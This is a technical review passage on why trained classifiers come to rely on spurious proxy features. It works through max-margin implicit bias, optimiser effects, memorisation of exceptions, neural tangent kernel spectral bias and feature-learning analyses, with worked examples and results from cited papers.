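Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent approaches the L2 maximum-margin classifier, even though the usual loss function has no margin term. For two classes, the standard loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*ys*)), which keeps falling as *ys* grows but never reaches zero. If a linear model can classify all the training data correctly, gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights indefinitely, and only their direction can converge.

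Once *ys* is large, an example's loss and its influence on the weight updates are both close to e^(−*ys*). An example with *ys* = 5 has about 150 times the influence of one with *ys* = 10. These differences increase as the weights grow, until only the examples with the smallest margin have any influence. The weights become a sum of those examples, each multiplied by its label and a nonnegative coefficient, which is the condition for the L2 maximum margin. In the two-point data, both examples move the weights along (1, 3), so gradient descent from zero reaches its final direction after one step.

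The theorem covers linear models with no intercept, meaning no constant added to the score. The data must be linearly separable, which means that some linear model classifies all of them correctly. The loss must be smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, and the step size must be fixed and small enough. Any starting point will do. After *k* steps the weights are

**w**(*k*) = **ŵ** log *k* + remainder

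where **ŵ** is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a *ys* of at least 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets.

The influence of **ŵ** relative to the starting weights grows very slowly, because log *k* does. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/*k*, but the error in the weights' direction falls only in proportion to 1/log *k*. Suppose the weights in the two-point example start at (3, −1), where both training points score zero. Gradient descent can only add multiples of (1, 3) to these starting weights. When the training loss has fallen to 0.001, the crossover value is about 0.87, so the model still follows the target on an ordinary conflict probe. The crossover value is 3.1 at a loss of 10⁻⁹, and it reaches 8 only at a loss of around 10⁻¹¹⁷, far lower than any real training run reaches. With starting weights a hundred times smaller, it is already 8.6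 at a loss of 0.001.

The maximum margin therefore describes training well when the starting weights are small, but can describe it poorly when they are large. *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization* (2026) analyses training from large weights, where the path first corrects the starting direction and then increases the margin.

A low training loss is also weak evidence that a model's reliance on particular features has stopped changing. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Training error was below 0.1% from pass 400 onward, but between passes 400 and 4,000 the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts both changes, because larger weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes even as the margin improves.

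### Procedures that approach the other margins

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to steepest descent, which at each step moves in the direction that reduces the loss most for a step of a given size, measured in any chosen norm. If the data are separable, the loss is exponential and the steps are small enough, the weights approach the maximum margin in that norm.

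Steepest descent in the L2 norm is gradient descent. In the L1 norm it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. In the two-point example, that weight is always *w*₂. In the L∞ norm every weight moves by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, so weights that start at zero stay equal. This correspondence between step and margin fails for squared loss, where the solution can depend on the step size. It also fails for AdaGrad, which shrinks each weight's steps as that weight's past gradients accumulate. Even with exponential loss, AdaGrad's final direction depends on the starting point and step size.

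Gradient descent can approach the L1 margin too, if the model has layers. In a two-layer diagonal linear network, each input passes through its own first-layer weight and its own second-layer weight, and the network adds up the results. The output is still a linear function of the inputs, but the effective weight on each input is a product of two trained numbers. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so a pair that is already large grows faster. Suppose the first-layer weights all start at *c*, the second-layer weights start at zero and the steps are very small. For the two-point data the equations then have an exact solution:

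crossover value = 9 + 48(*w*₁/*c*²)²

Here *w*₁ is the effective weight on the target. Early in training it is close to zero, so the crossover value is 9, as for an ordinary linear model. As *w*₁ grows, the crossover value rises without limit, approaching the L1 solution, in which the target no longer matters.

| Starting weight *c* | Crossover at a loss of 0.001 | Crossover at a loss of one billionth |
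|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 16.5 | 30 |

With *c* = 0.1, the crossover value is already about 286 at a loss of 0.001. The same dependence appears on other data. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) examines how starting scale, training accuracy and depth together determine how close a diagonal network comes to the L1 maximum margin, and notes that very small starting weights take a long time to grow. For squared loss, *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) also reports that small starting weights lead to a low L1 norm and large ones to a low L2 norm. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that infinitesimally small starting weights lead to a modified L1 norm in deeper diagonal networks and in a more general two-layer kind.

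Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Large and small gradients then produce steps of similar size, much as in a sign-based method. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam approaches the L∞ maximum margin in linear classification. Their theorem assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, that the step sizes shrink towards zero, and that the stability constant is zero. Practitioners add this constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, to the divisor to avoid dividing by nearly zero.

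With a positive constant, the gradients eventually become small compared with the constant, and Adam then behaves like gradient descent and approaches the L2 margin. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that for a small constant, the model first comes close to the L∞ margin and approaches the L2 margin only much later. In a rough calculation for the two-point example, the weights start at zero and stay equal until the gradients reach about 10⁻⁸, when both weights are around 4.6. Raising the crossover value from 3 to 6 would then require a training loss near 10⁻²⁸, so the value would stay close to 3 in any practical run.

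Batch size, the number of examples used for each step, can also change the result. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam approaches the L2 margin when each step uses a single example. Signum, which uses only the signs of averaged gradients, approaches the L∞ margin for any batch size. Papers sometimes name the same margin after different norms. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) calls the margin of sign-based methods the L1 margin, because fixing the L∞ norm of the weights amounts to measuring distances between inputs in the L1 norm.

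### The answer can depend on the coordinates

The L1 and L∞ results assume that each feature has its own input. Suppose the model instead receives (*t* + 3*p*)/√2 and (*t* − 3*p*)/√2, which carry the same information and keep the distances between examples the same. The L2 solution is still *t* + 9*p*. But the L∞ solution now gives the inputs weights of 1 and −1, so *t* cancels and only the proxy remains, as it did before with L1. The L1 solution now uses only the first input, which gives *t* + 3*p*, as L∞ did before.

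A pixel in a photograph usually carries information about both the object and its surroundings. So the low crossover value of the L∞ solution in the original coordinates is not a reason to expect that sign-based training generally reduces reliance on proxies.

### One exception should be enough

If we add a single training example in which the proxy is wrong, with *t* = 1, *p* = −1 and label +1, the weights must satisfy *w*₁ − 3*w*₂ ≥ 1 as well as *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ ≥ 1. Averaging the two conditions gives *w*₁ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0) in all three norms. This one example removes all reliance on the proxy, even if the proxy is right in a million others.

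Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why models trained to recognize cows rely on the grass behind them. Shape is enough to identify the animal, and a few of the photographs show cows on beaches, so a maximum-margin classifier should apparently ignore the grass. The researchers studied tasks that ought to be easy, in which the target determines the label, its distribution never changes, and it occupies different input dimensions from the proxy. The proxy takes only two values in training and is independent of the target within each class. Models can still come to rely on the proxy because of two properties of the training data, which the paper calls statistical skew and geometric skew.

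Statistical skew arises because training stops. At the start every example has about the same loss and pulls equally hard. If the proxy agrees with the label in 95% of examples, the average pull in our example is along (1, 2.7), which leads to a score proportional to *t* + 8.1*p*. The exceptions then have the largest losses and push the proxy's weight back down, but their push weakens as their losses shrink. With exponential loss and very small steps, the proxy's contribution to the score settles at

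3*w*₂ = ½ ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 1.5

Meanwhile, *w*₁ grows with the logarithm of the training time. The crossover value, 3*w*₂/*w*₁, is about 0.24 when the training loss is 0.001, and 0.07 when it is one billionth. At either loss, the model answers ordinary conflict probes correctly, but at the higher loss it would follow a proxy five times the usual size. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that the proxy's share of the output shrinks as 1/ln(time), and that it shrinks more slowly the more often the proxy agrees with the label.

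To isolate this effect in neural networks, researchers made two copies of a set of images, one with the proxy matching the label and one with it opposing the label, then duplicated the matching copy until it was ten times as large. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin classifier, because the distinct points are the same. But networks trained on the duplicated data lost more accuracy than networks trained without the duplicates when the size of the proxy or its correlation with the label changed. This happened with a fully connected network on handwritten digits and with a residual network on small photographs.

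### When some examples are hard

Geometric skew doesn't depend on stopping training early. Suppose one of the red circles is blurred, giving it a target value of only 0.2, while the exception has a clear shape with *t* = 1. A model that uses only the target needs a weight of 5 to give the blurred circle a score of 1. The L2 solution instead computes the score as 1.67*t* + 0.67*p*, so colour contributes 0.67 of the blurred circle's score. Changing that circle from red to blue lowers its score from 1 to −0.33, so the model gets it wrong even though shape determined every label in training.

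Real datasets tend to have this structure because the proxy agrees with the label in most examples, so most of the hard examples are among them too. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights a maximum-margin classifier needs for the target features grow with the number of training images. They suspect that larger samples contain more rare, difficult images, but they don't prove it. Let *r* be the size of the target weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole dataset. When the proxy's values are +1 and −1, its weight satisfies

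1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w*ₚ ≤ 1/*r* − 1

If the exceptions are so few that *r* = 0.01, the proxy's weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the proxy then lowers the score by at least 1.6, which is enough to change the answer for any example with a *ys* of 1. If *r* = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. The bounds are loose for values of *r* in between, and they limit the proxy's weight itself, not its size relative to the target's weight.

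The same geometry can cause failures even when colour and label aren't correlated. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of the training images in a set of cat and dog pictures blue and a minority green, regardless of label. When every test image was green, a residual network lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers trace this to a less visible correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels. Checking that each colour occurs equally often with each label would not have revealed it.

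### Memorising the exceptions

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that a linear model can rely more on a proxy than on a target feature that predicts the label perfectly, even when no example is harder than another. Their inputs had 300 dimensions. One was the label itself, one was a proxy that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the proxy agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

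The model classified all the training data correctly, with a loss around 10⁻⁹, but scored below 40% on the test. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the proxy agreed with the label and about 30% of those where the proxy disagreed. Its overall test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data.

The model can memorise exceptions because each training example has its own random noise pattern, and giving weight to that pattern corrects the example's score. With *d* noise dimensions, the correction raises the exception's own score in proportion to *d*, while its accidental effect on another example's score grows only as √*d*. Memorising therefore adds little to the sum of squared weights when *d* is large. If we ignore the accidental effects, raising *k* exceptions from a *ys* of −1 to +1 adds about 4*k*/*d* to that sum, which is 0.13 for 10 exceptions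 and 300 dimensions. The amplified proxy adds another 0.01, whereas using the target alone adds 1.

The accidental effects increase the size of the weights needed, so the theorem of Puli and colleagues requires *d* to be large compared with *k*. It also requires fewer than a tenth of the examples to be exceptions and the proxy to be sufficiently amplified. Under those conditions, the maximum-margin classifier almost certainly gives the proxy more influence than the target and does no better than chance on new exceptions. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

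### A loss that stops rewarding large margins

Puli and colleagues propose changing the loss to favor models that give every training example the same *ys*. A model that follows a perfect target can do this, while one that follows the proxy tends to give higher values to examples where the proxy agrees with the label. They prove that in their linear task, with fewer dimensions than examples, the only linear classifier with the same *ys* on every example is the one that uses the target alone.

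They therefore tried four losses that fall until *ys* reaches some threshold and then rise. The simplest adds a penalty on the square of the score:

loss = log(1 + e^(−*ys*)) + *λs*²

Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Earlier researchers had proposed the same penalty for a different reason. Puli and colleagues tested it on CelebA faces, Waterbirds and a collection of online comments, where mentions of demographic groups are a proxy for toxicity. They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and proxy where the model is least accurate.

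| Loss | Group labels available for tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Squared penalty | Yes | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary | No | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Squared penalty | No | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

These results are averages over only two seeds, and the ordinary loss's 72.8% has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. But all four losses beat the ordinary one on every dataset, with and without group labels. High learning rates and strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, also improved the ordinary loss's result on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think these settings keep the margins from growing, much as the penalty does.

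The method depends on training examples where the proxy disagrees with the label. If the proxy is perfect, as in the two-point data, every linear classifier gives both examples the same *ys*. Gradient descent from zero with the squared penalty would still move along (1, 3) and arrive at *t* + 9*p*.

### Why larger models can do worse on minorities

If a model relies on a proxy because it can memorise the exceptions, giving it more capacity to memorise could make the problem worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* when they increased the size of the model while weighting the loss so that each combination of label and proxy counted equally. They used two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, where the label was blond hair and the proxy was gender.

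| Dataset | Model size | Error on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Large networks with no training errors | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Large models with no training errors | 42.4% at best |

Average error improved with size in both cases. Without the weighting, error on the worst group was high at every size.

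Sagawa and colleagues explain the pattern by counting how many examples each rule leaves to memorise. Suppose the noisy target gives the wrong answer for 16% of 1,000 training examples, and the proxy for 5%. A large model has to memorise 160 examples if it follows the target, but only 50 if it follows the proxy. Memorising more examples increases the norm of the weights, so the minimum-norm solution follows the proxy. A small model can't memorise either set, and because the weighted loss penalises errors on the minority heavily, it gets a lower loss by following the target.

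They tested this explanation on artificial data. When they replaced the proxy with noise, or made the groups equally large, bigger models no longer did worse on the worst group. Increasing model size hurt worst-group performance more when the proxy was less noisy relative to the target or the majority group was larger. They also proved that in a linear version where the majority group makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples and there are enough noise inputs, the maximum-margin classifier is wrong on at least two thirds of the worst group. With no noise inputs, the error on that group can be below a quarter.

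The target feature doesn't determine the label here, unlike in the work of Puli and of Nagarajan. The proxy is therefore informative, and relying on it to some extent can improve ordinary predictions, as *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for regression. But the optimal amount of reliance doesn't explain why the larger models do so much worse on the minority, since the data and the weighted loss are the same at every model size.

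Weighting the loss fails for large models because the loss has an exponential tail. Once *ys* is large, multiplying an example's loss by 100 has the same effect as lowering its *ys* by ln 100, or about 4.6. This fixed shift becomes negligible as the scores grow, so the model approaches the same maximum margin as it would without weighting. Discarding majority examples changes the maximum margin, because it reduces the number of examples that a target-based rule has to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had 15.1% error on the worst group and 11.1% on average. The best small network trained on all the data with weighting had 25.6% error on the worst group and 11.3% on average.

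Weighting the exceptions more heavily should remove statistical skew, which arises because the two groups have unequal total influence on training. It shouldn't change geometric skew or how hard it is to memorise examples. In the large networks, weighting failed and discarding examples worked, so statistical skew was probably not their main problem.

### What a linear model leaves out

In all these derivations the features are inputs whose size is fixed before training. A deep network computes its own features and can enlarge or shrink them, so "three times as large" has no fixed meaning inside it. Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies directly to the last layer only if the layers below stop changing and make the classes linearly separable. It also applies when some other layer of a ReLU network is the only one trained, if the loss goes to zero and the units stop switching on and off. When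 all the layers train together, we can't tell from a bias towards small weights which features the network computes, and many different networks can have equally small weights.

A linear model also can't use nonlinear features such as the slab coordinates of Shah and colleagues or the exclusive-or feature of Hermann and Lampinen, so we can't use its margin to explain why networks that could learn those features relied on simpler ones.

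When the data are so noisy that no linear model can classify every training example correctly, the logistic loss usually has a single best solution, and gradient descent finds it whatever the scale of the features. The margin of a linear classifier therefore can't explain why the nonlinear networks of Hermann and colleagues over-relied on the amplified feature in such data.

Differences between random seeds are also hard to explain this way. Copies of a linear model that start from small weights and train on the same separable data end up relying on each feature to nearly the same degree, unlike the copies of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

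## What does theory predict for nonlinear networks?

A nonlinear network learns its own features, which makes it much harder to analyse than a linear model. Most theories therefore limit how much the features can change during training. The most restrictive theories keep the features fixed at their initial values, while recent work analyses how small networks learn features from scratch.

### When one feature uses up the gradient

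With logistic loss, an example's influence on the weights shrinks as *ys*, the label times the network's output, grows. Once some feature has raised *ys* from 0 to 5, that influence is about 75 times weaker for every feature in the example, including those the network hasn't learned yet.

Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their simplified dataset, one property appears in every example of a class and a second property appears in only some. The network learns the common property first, which slows its learning of the rarer one.

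Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea from the speed of learning to its end point. They consider networks so wide that each weight barely moves during training. The output is then almost a linear function of the weights, and the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights act as a huge set of fixed features. The researchers combine these derivatives, over all the training examples, into independent patterns. Pattern *j* has a strength *sⱼ*, and the trained network has a response *zⱼ* to it, which is how much of its output follows that pattern. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger lowers the final response to *j*:

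d*zⱼ*/d(*sᵢ*²) < 0

The theorem covers two features that overlap slightly in the training examples. If feature 1 is the stronger, then d*z*₂/d(*s*₁²) is negative, so increasing its strength *s*₁ reduces the network's response *z*₂ to feature 2. The proof assumes two classes, logistic loss with a small penalty on squared weights, and derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights that stay fixed during training.

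They also showed the effect in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units. Trained to separate two classes of points in a plane, it first learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could just separate the classes. The network now ignored the vertical coordinate, even though its boundary passed very close to the points. Training for longer, switching to Adam and adding several standard regularisers did not restore the curved boundary.

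The theorem fits the proxy problem less well than the name suggests. The patterns are at right angles, so two of them can't both agree with the label on every example. A perfect target and a perfect proxy therefore never appear as two competing features. In the two-point data, for instance, the only pattern is (1, 3), which combines the two. The proof also needs the overlap to be small, but a proxy usually accompanies the target in nearly every example. Hermann and colleagues add that the strength of a pattern mixes predictivity with availability, so the theorem can't show which of them causes the starvation.

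The theory led to a practical remedy, the squared penalty on scores that Puli and colleagues later tested. Pezeshki and colleagues found that when this penalty replaces the penalty on the weights, the strengths cancel out of the equations. If the network can fit any set of scores, every training example then settles at the same *ys*, as Puli and colleagues intended.

### The neural tangent kernel

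The frozen derivatives also define the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a small training step on one input *x′* changes the output at another input *x*:

*k*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ (∂*f*(*x*)/∂*θₖ*)(∂*f*(*x′*)/∂*θₖ*)

The sum runs over all the weights *θₖ*. In an infinitely wide network of the usual kind, the kernel stays the same throughout training. Its eigenfunctions are the patterns of output that the kernel only rescales when it acts on them, and the rescaling factor is the eigenvalue *κ*. With squared error and very small steps, the network learns each pattern separately:

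remaining error along pattern *i* = e^(−*κᵢτ*) × initial error

Here *τ* is the training time. If one eigenvalue is nine times another, the error along the stronger pattern falls by a factor of 512 in the time it takes the error along the weaker one to halve. Researchers call this preference for patterns with large eigenvalues spectral bias. In kernel theories, a proxy has an advantage if it lies along these patterns.

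### Why an "unbiased" linear network can still favour the proxy

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to explain why amplifying a feature increased reliance on it in ReLU networks but hardly at all in linear ones. Their theory uses the same two features as their experiments. The target has scale *a*ₜ and an average value of *m*ₜ in the positive class and −*m*ₜ in the negative class. The corresponding values for the proxy are *a*ₚ and ±*m*ₚ. A larger average makes a feature more predictive. They assume an infinitely wide two-layer network and classes packed tightly around their averages, and they replace the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

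They measure a network's sensitivity *ζ* to each feature by rescaling the feature in part of the formula for the network's output, calculating how well the new output function aligns with the old one, and taking derivatives of that alignment with respect to the scale.

Their Theorem 3 states that in a linear network |*ζ*ₚ| − |*ζ*ₜ| is always zero, whatever the scales. In a ReLU network, according to Theorem 4, the difference is zero for the first eight derivatives, and at the ninth it equals a positive number times

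*a*ₚ²*m*ₚ² − *a*ₜ²*m*ₜ²

The ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and average. If both features are equally predictive, this is the one with the larger scale. The network becomes more sensitive to a proxy with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a target with 0.90 once the proxy's scale is about 1.24 times the target's.

Theorem 3 seems to say that a linear network ignores scale, but the paper's own formulas imply otherwise. According to its Theorem 1, the linear kernel has a single eigenfunction, proportional to the dot product of the input with the centre of the positive class. The input is (*a*ₜ*t*, *a*ₚ*p*) and the centre is (*a*ₜ*m*ₜ, *a*ₚ*m*ₚ). Multiplying them out, which the statement of the theorem does not do, shows that the linear network's output rises and falls with

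*a*ₜ²*m*ₜ*t* + *a*ₚ²*m*ₚ*p*

Each feature's weight is its squared scale times its class average. When the features are equally predictive and the proxy is three times as large as the target, the solution is proportional to *t* + 9*p*, which matches the L2 solution for the two-point data. They match because classes packed tightly around their averages are almost two points.

Theorem 3 is still correct because it concerns the sensitivity measure, not these weights. A linear network's output is one eigenfunction times a constant. The rescaling in the definition of *ζ* changes only this constant, which normalising the alignment removes. The alignment therefore stays at 1 and all its derivatives are zero, even for a network that gives the proxy nine times the weight of the target. This means the theorem can't explain why the linear networks in the experiments stayed close to the optimal classifier,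 but the frequent disagreements between target and proxy in those data can.

By the same measure, the effect in ReLU networks is very small. The approximate ReLU output contains the same linear term plus a second eigenfunction, and the sensitivity depends on how rescaling changes the balance between them. For two features of equal scale and predictivity, doubling the scale of one in the paper's formulas lowers the alignment from 1 by only about one part in four million. Theorem 4 gives the direction of the preference, but it doesn't explain the size of the shortcut bias that Hermann and colleagues measured.

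### Large groups and noisy features

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption of tightly packed classes. They study a linear network trained on data that form several clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, each with its own size, centre and variance. They prove that directions pointing towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. A proxy that matches the label in most examples creates these large clusters.

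In the coloured-shapes example, suppose shape (*t*) always gives the right label and colour (*p*) gives it 95% of the time, but the network receives both as numbers with added noise of variance *σ*². The eigenfunctions are then *t* + *p*, with eigenvalue 1.9 + *σ*², and *t* − *p*, with eigenvalue 0.1 + *σ*². The network quickly learns the sum, which uses shape and colour equally. It can separate the two only by learning the difference, which it does slowly. The crossover value (colour's weight relative to shape's) starts near 0.9 and falls as the network learns the difference.

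| Noise variance | How many times faster the network learns *t* + *p* than *t* − *p* | Crossover value after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.76 |

Without noise, the network eventually stops using colour, but with noise it continues to use colour however long it trains. Lim and colleagues prove this more generally for squared error. Large clusters keep more influence on the trained network, and this imbalance comes from the variance within the clusters.

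The formula describes the minimum of the error on unlimited data, so any method that finds this minimum, not just gradient descent, will have the same lasting reliance on colour. Some of this reliance is statistically correct, because noise in the shape reading makes colour an informative proxy. The kernel is needed only to explain the speeds.

Lim and colleagues also argue that the preference for large margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. They show that when the squared penalty on scores is very strong, a linear network trained with logistic loss approaches the solution for squared error, which still relies on the proxy. A strong penalty keeps the scores close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly a straight line, and a straight line plus a squared penalty is a squared error. This is consistent with the result from Puli and colleagues, where removing the preference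 for large margins was enough because the target in their linear task has no noise, as in the first row of the table.

In a deeper network, ResNet-18, Lim and colleagues measured how closely different labelings of the training images aligned with the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the labels the network followed were better aligned than the correct ones. The researchers chose the followed labels from the network's predictions, so the higher accuracy they report for them is expected. The alignment is a separate measurement, and in a smaller network it rose as they enlarged the patch that served as the proxy. They acknowledge a difficulty for predictions based on eigenvalues, which is that a cluster centre far from the origin raises the eigenvalue but can lower the feature's weight after training. The feature a network learns first therefore need not be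 the one it relies on most in the end.

### A network that learns its own features

A frozen network learns each pattern at a fixed rate, but in an ordinary network, a neuron that has begun to detect a feature learns it faster, so a small lead can grow. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network in which both layers train at the same time.

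Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, *y* = −*x*₁*x*₂, so it is +1 when they differ. The third number, *x*₃, is the proxy, which equals the label except in a share *q* of the examples (the exceptions). The remaining *d* − 3 numbers are random. The network trains on a fresh batch at every step, so it can't memorise the exceptions as the linear models of Puli and colleagues did.

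Training begins with a very short phase in which each neuron's weight on *x*₃ comes to match the sign of its output weight *a*. The weight on *x*₃ starts small and random, while *a* may be positive or negative. If their signs agree, the neuron already pushes the network's output towards the proxy, and gradient descent strengthens the weight on *x*₃. If they differ, that weight shrinks, passes through zero and grows with the opposite sign. With learning rate *η*, all the signs agree after about √(log *d*/*d*)/*η* steps.

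The weight on *x*₃ then grows exponentially for about log log *d*/*η* steps. The weights for XOR grow at a similar percentage rate, but their initial push is about √*d* times smaller, or 100 times smaller when *d* is 10,000. By the end of this phase, the sign of *x*₃ determines the network's answer on almost every input.

Most of the training time belongs to the last phase. If *γ* is the typical *ys* on examples where the proxy is right, the exceptions have a *ys* of about −*γ*. The weight *w*₃ on the proxy changes at each step by about

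*ηw*₃(1 − *q* − 1/(1 + e^(−*γ*)))

As *γ* grows, the last fraction approaches 1 and the growth slows. The XOR weights also grow more slowly, at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−*γ*). This is gradient starvation again, but here the network learns both features itself.

The paper's Theorem 3.2 describes the network after a number of steps proportional to log *d*/*η*, or slightly fewer for larger starting weights. With probability at least 1 − *d*^(−*C*), where *C* is a large constant,

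accuracy where the proxy is right ≥ 1 − *d*^(−*C*)

accuracy on the exceptions ≤ *d*^(−*C*)

As *d* grows, these approach 100% and 0%. Without a proxy, a network of this kind learns XOR in about the same number of steps.

The theorem requires small starting weights, enough neurons, batches much larger than *d*, and vanishingly rare exceptions, with *q* much smaller than 1/log *d*. This last condition limits only the share of exceptions, so each of these large batches can still contain many of them, and the network can get nearly all of them wrong. The theorem covers training only up to a particular time, so it doesn't establish whether the network would learn XOR if training continued.

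### What happens if the exceptions are common

If *q* stays constant as *d* grows, the proof no longer works, because the weight on the proxy eventually overshoots and starts to shrink. In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 neurons, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that when *q* was large enough, some neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network then classified the exceptions correctly. Other neurons had learned the proxy and kept it.

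A simplified model of a single neuron suggests why the target can catch up. If the network uses only the proxy, its *ys* settles at log((1 − *q*)/*q*), where its confidence matches how often the proxy is right. With 10% exceptions it is 90% confident. The examples where the proxy is right then push its weight up exactly as hard as the exceptions push it down. Both groups push the XOR weight up, because XOR gives the right answer in both, so this weight keeps growing. It overtakes the proxy's weight after a time of about

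log(√*γ*\*/*w*₀) / (2*q*(1 − *q*)*γ*\*), where *γ*\* = log((1 − *q*)/*q*)

and *w*₀ is the XOR weight when the proxy has settled. The times below are for *w*₀ = 0.001, in units of 1/*η* steps.

| Share of exceptions | Time until XOR overtakes the proxy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
| 1% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 571 |

The waiting time grows without limit as the exceptions disappear. LaBonte and Muthukumar present this as preliminary evidence because the model ignores interactions between neurons and most of the effect of the XOR weight on the scores.

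Earlier experiments support the same conclusion for harder features. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained two-layer networks on parities, which are products of several ±1 inputs. Parities of more inputs are harder to learn. In the XOR task, the target is the product of two inputs and the proxy is a single input. In one of the paper's tasks, the target was a product of ten inputs and the proxy a product of four, and the target and proxy agreed in 90% of examples.

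The networks learned the target later when the proxy was simpler or agreed with the target more often, and even a proxy almost as complex as the target slowed learning noticeably. Raising the agreement had little effect up to a threshold, after which the delay increased sharply. Even with 99% agreement, the networks eventually fitted the target perfectly. This is compatible with Theorem 3.2, because Qiu and colleagues let training continue and did not make the examples where the proxy and target disagree vanishingly rare.

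Qiu and colleagues also found separate groups of neurons for the two features, and the proxy neurons continued to encode the proxy after the network had learned the target. Refitting the last layer on balanced data worked mainly by reducing the weights attached to those neurons. The separation is probably less clean in image classifiers, since some units in the skin-lesion network of Le and colleagues responded to both features.

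Networks don't always learn the proxy before the target. Qiu and colleagues found that networks learned both at the same time for staircase functions, which are sums of products of increasing length in which the short products help the network learn the long ones. Some methods for reducing reliance on proxies assume that the mistakes a network makes early in training identify the exceptions. Qiu and colleagues' counterexample shows that these methods can fail completely when the network learns the two features together.

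### Training examples as players in a game

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) assumes that a network contains one subnetwork for the target and another for the proxy, and models which one the training examples will strengthen. Each example is a player with two strategies, training mainly one subnetwork or mainly the other with its gradient. Its payoff is the fall in its own loss after an update. More examples adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, and a few switch at random.

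An example gains most when the others in its batch train the same subnetwork. Without random switching, the system can therefore stay in a state where every example trains the target subnetwork or one where every example trains the proxy subnetwork. Li and colleagues prove that when random switches are very rare, the system spends almost all its time in one of these states, and that the batch size determines which. It is the proxy state if every update uses the whole dataset, and the target state if updates use random mini-batches of a large dataset.

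Suppose every example follows the proxy, and then a handful switch to the target. With full batches, the average update still trains the proxy subnetwork, so those few examples gain little and soon switch back. With mini-batches, they sometimes land in the same batch by chance and get the full benefit of a shared update. Under the theorem's conditions, that benefit is larger for the target than for the proxy, so other examples switch too.

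The result for full batches holds only while the proxy subnetwork's lead in training over the target subnetwork is small enough. If an example that follows one strategy trains the other strategy's subnetwork a fifth as strongly as its own, and the target subnetwork is untrained, the paper's payoffs favour the proxy only until its subnetwork is about 29% trained. After that, the proxy has so little error left to remove that the payoffs favour the target, even with full batches. The theorem's stated condition limits the target's lead instead of the proxy's, which seems to be a sign error.

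The experiments give only partial support. Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, where colour matched the label 90% of the time. The examples' gradients separated mainly by colour after full-batch training and mainly by digit after training with batches of 128. Accuracy on ordinary test data was 97.1% with full batches and 98.1% with mini-batches. A network that used only colour would score about 90%, so even the full-batch network was far from relying on colour completely, and it must have correctly classified at least 71% of the digits whose colour did not match the label.

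In this account, noise in the data has the opposite effect to noise from batches. The more the network can reduce its loss by memorising noise, the less error remains to train the target subnetwork. Adding random noise to the digits did increase the networks' reliance on colour, and smaller batches reduced it.

### Where the predictions differ

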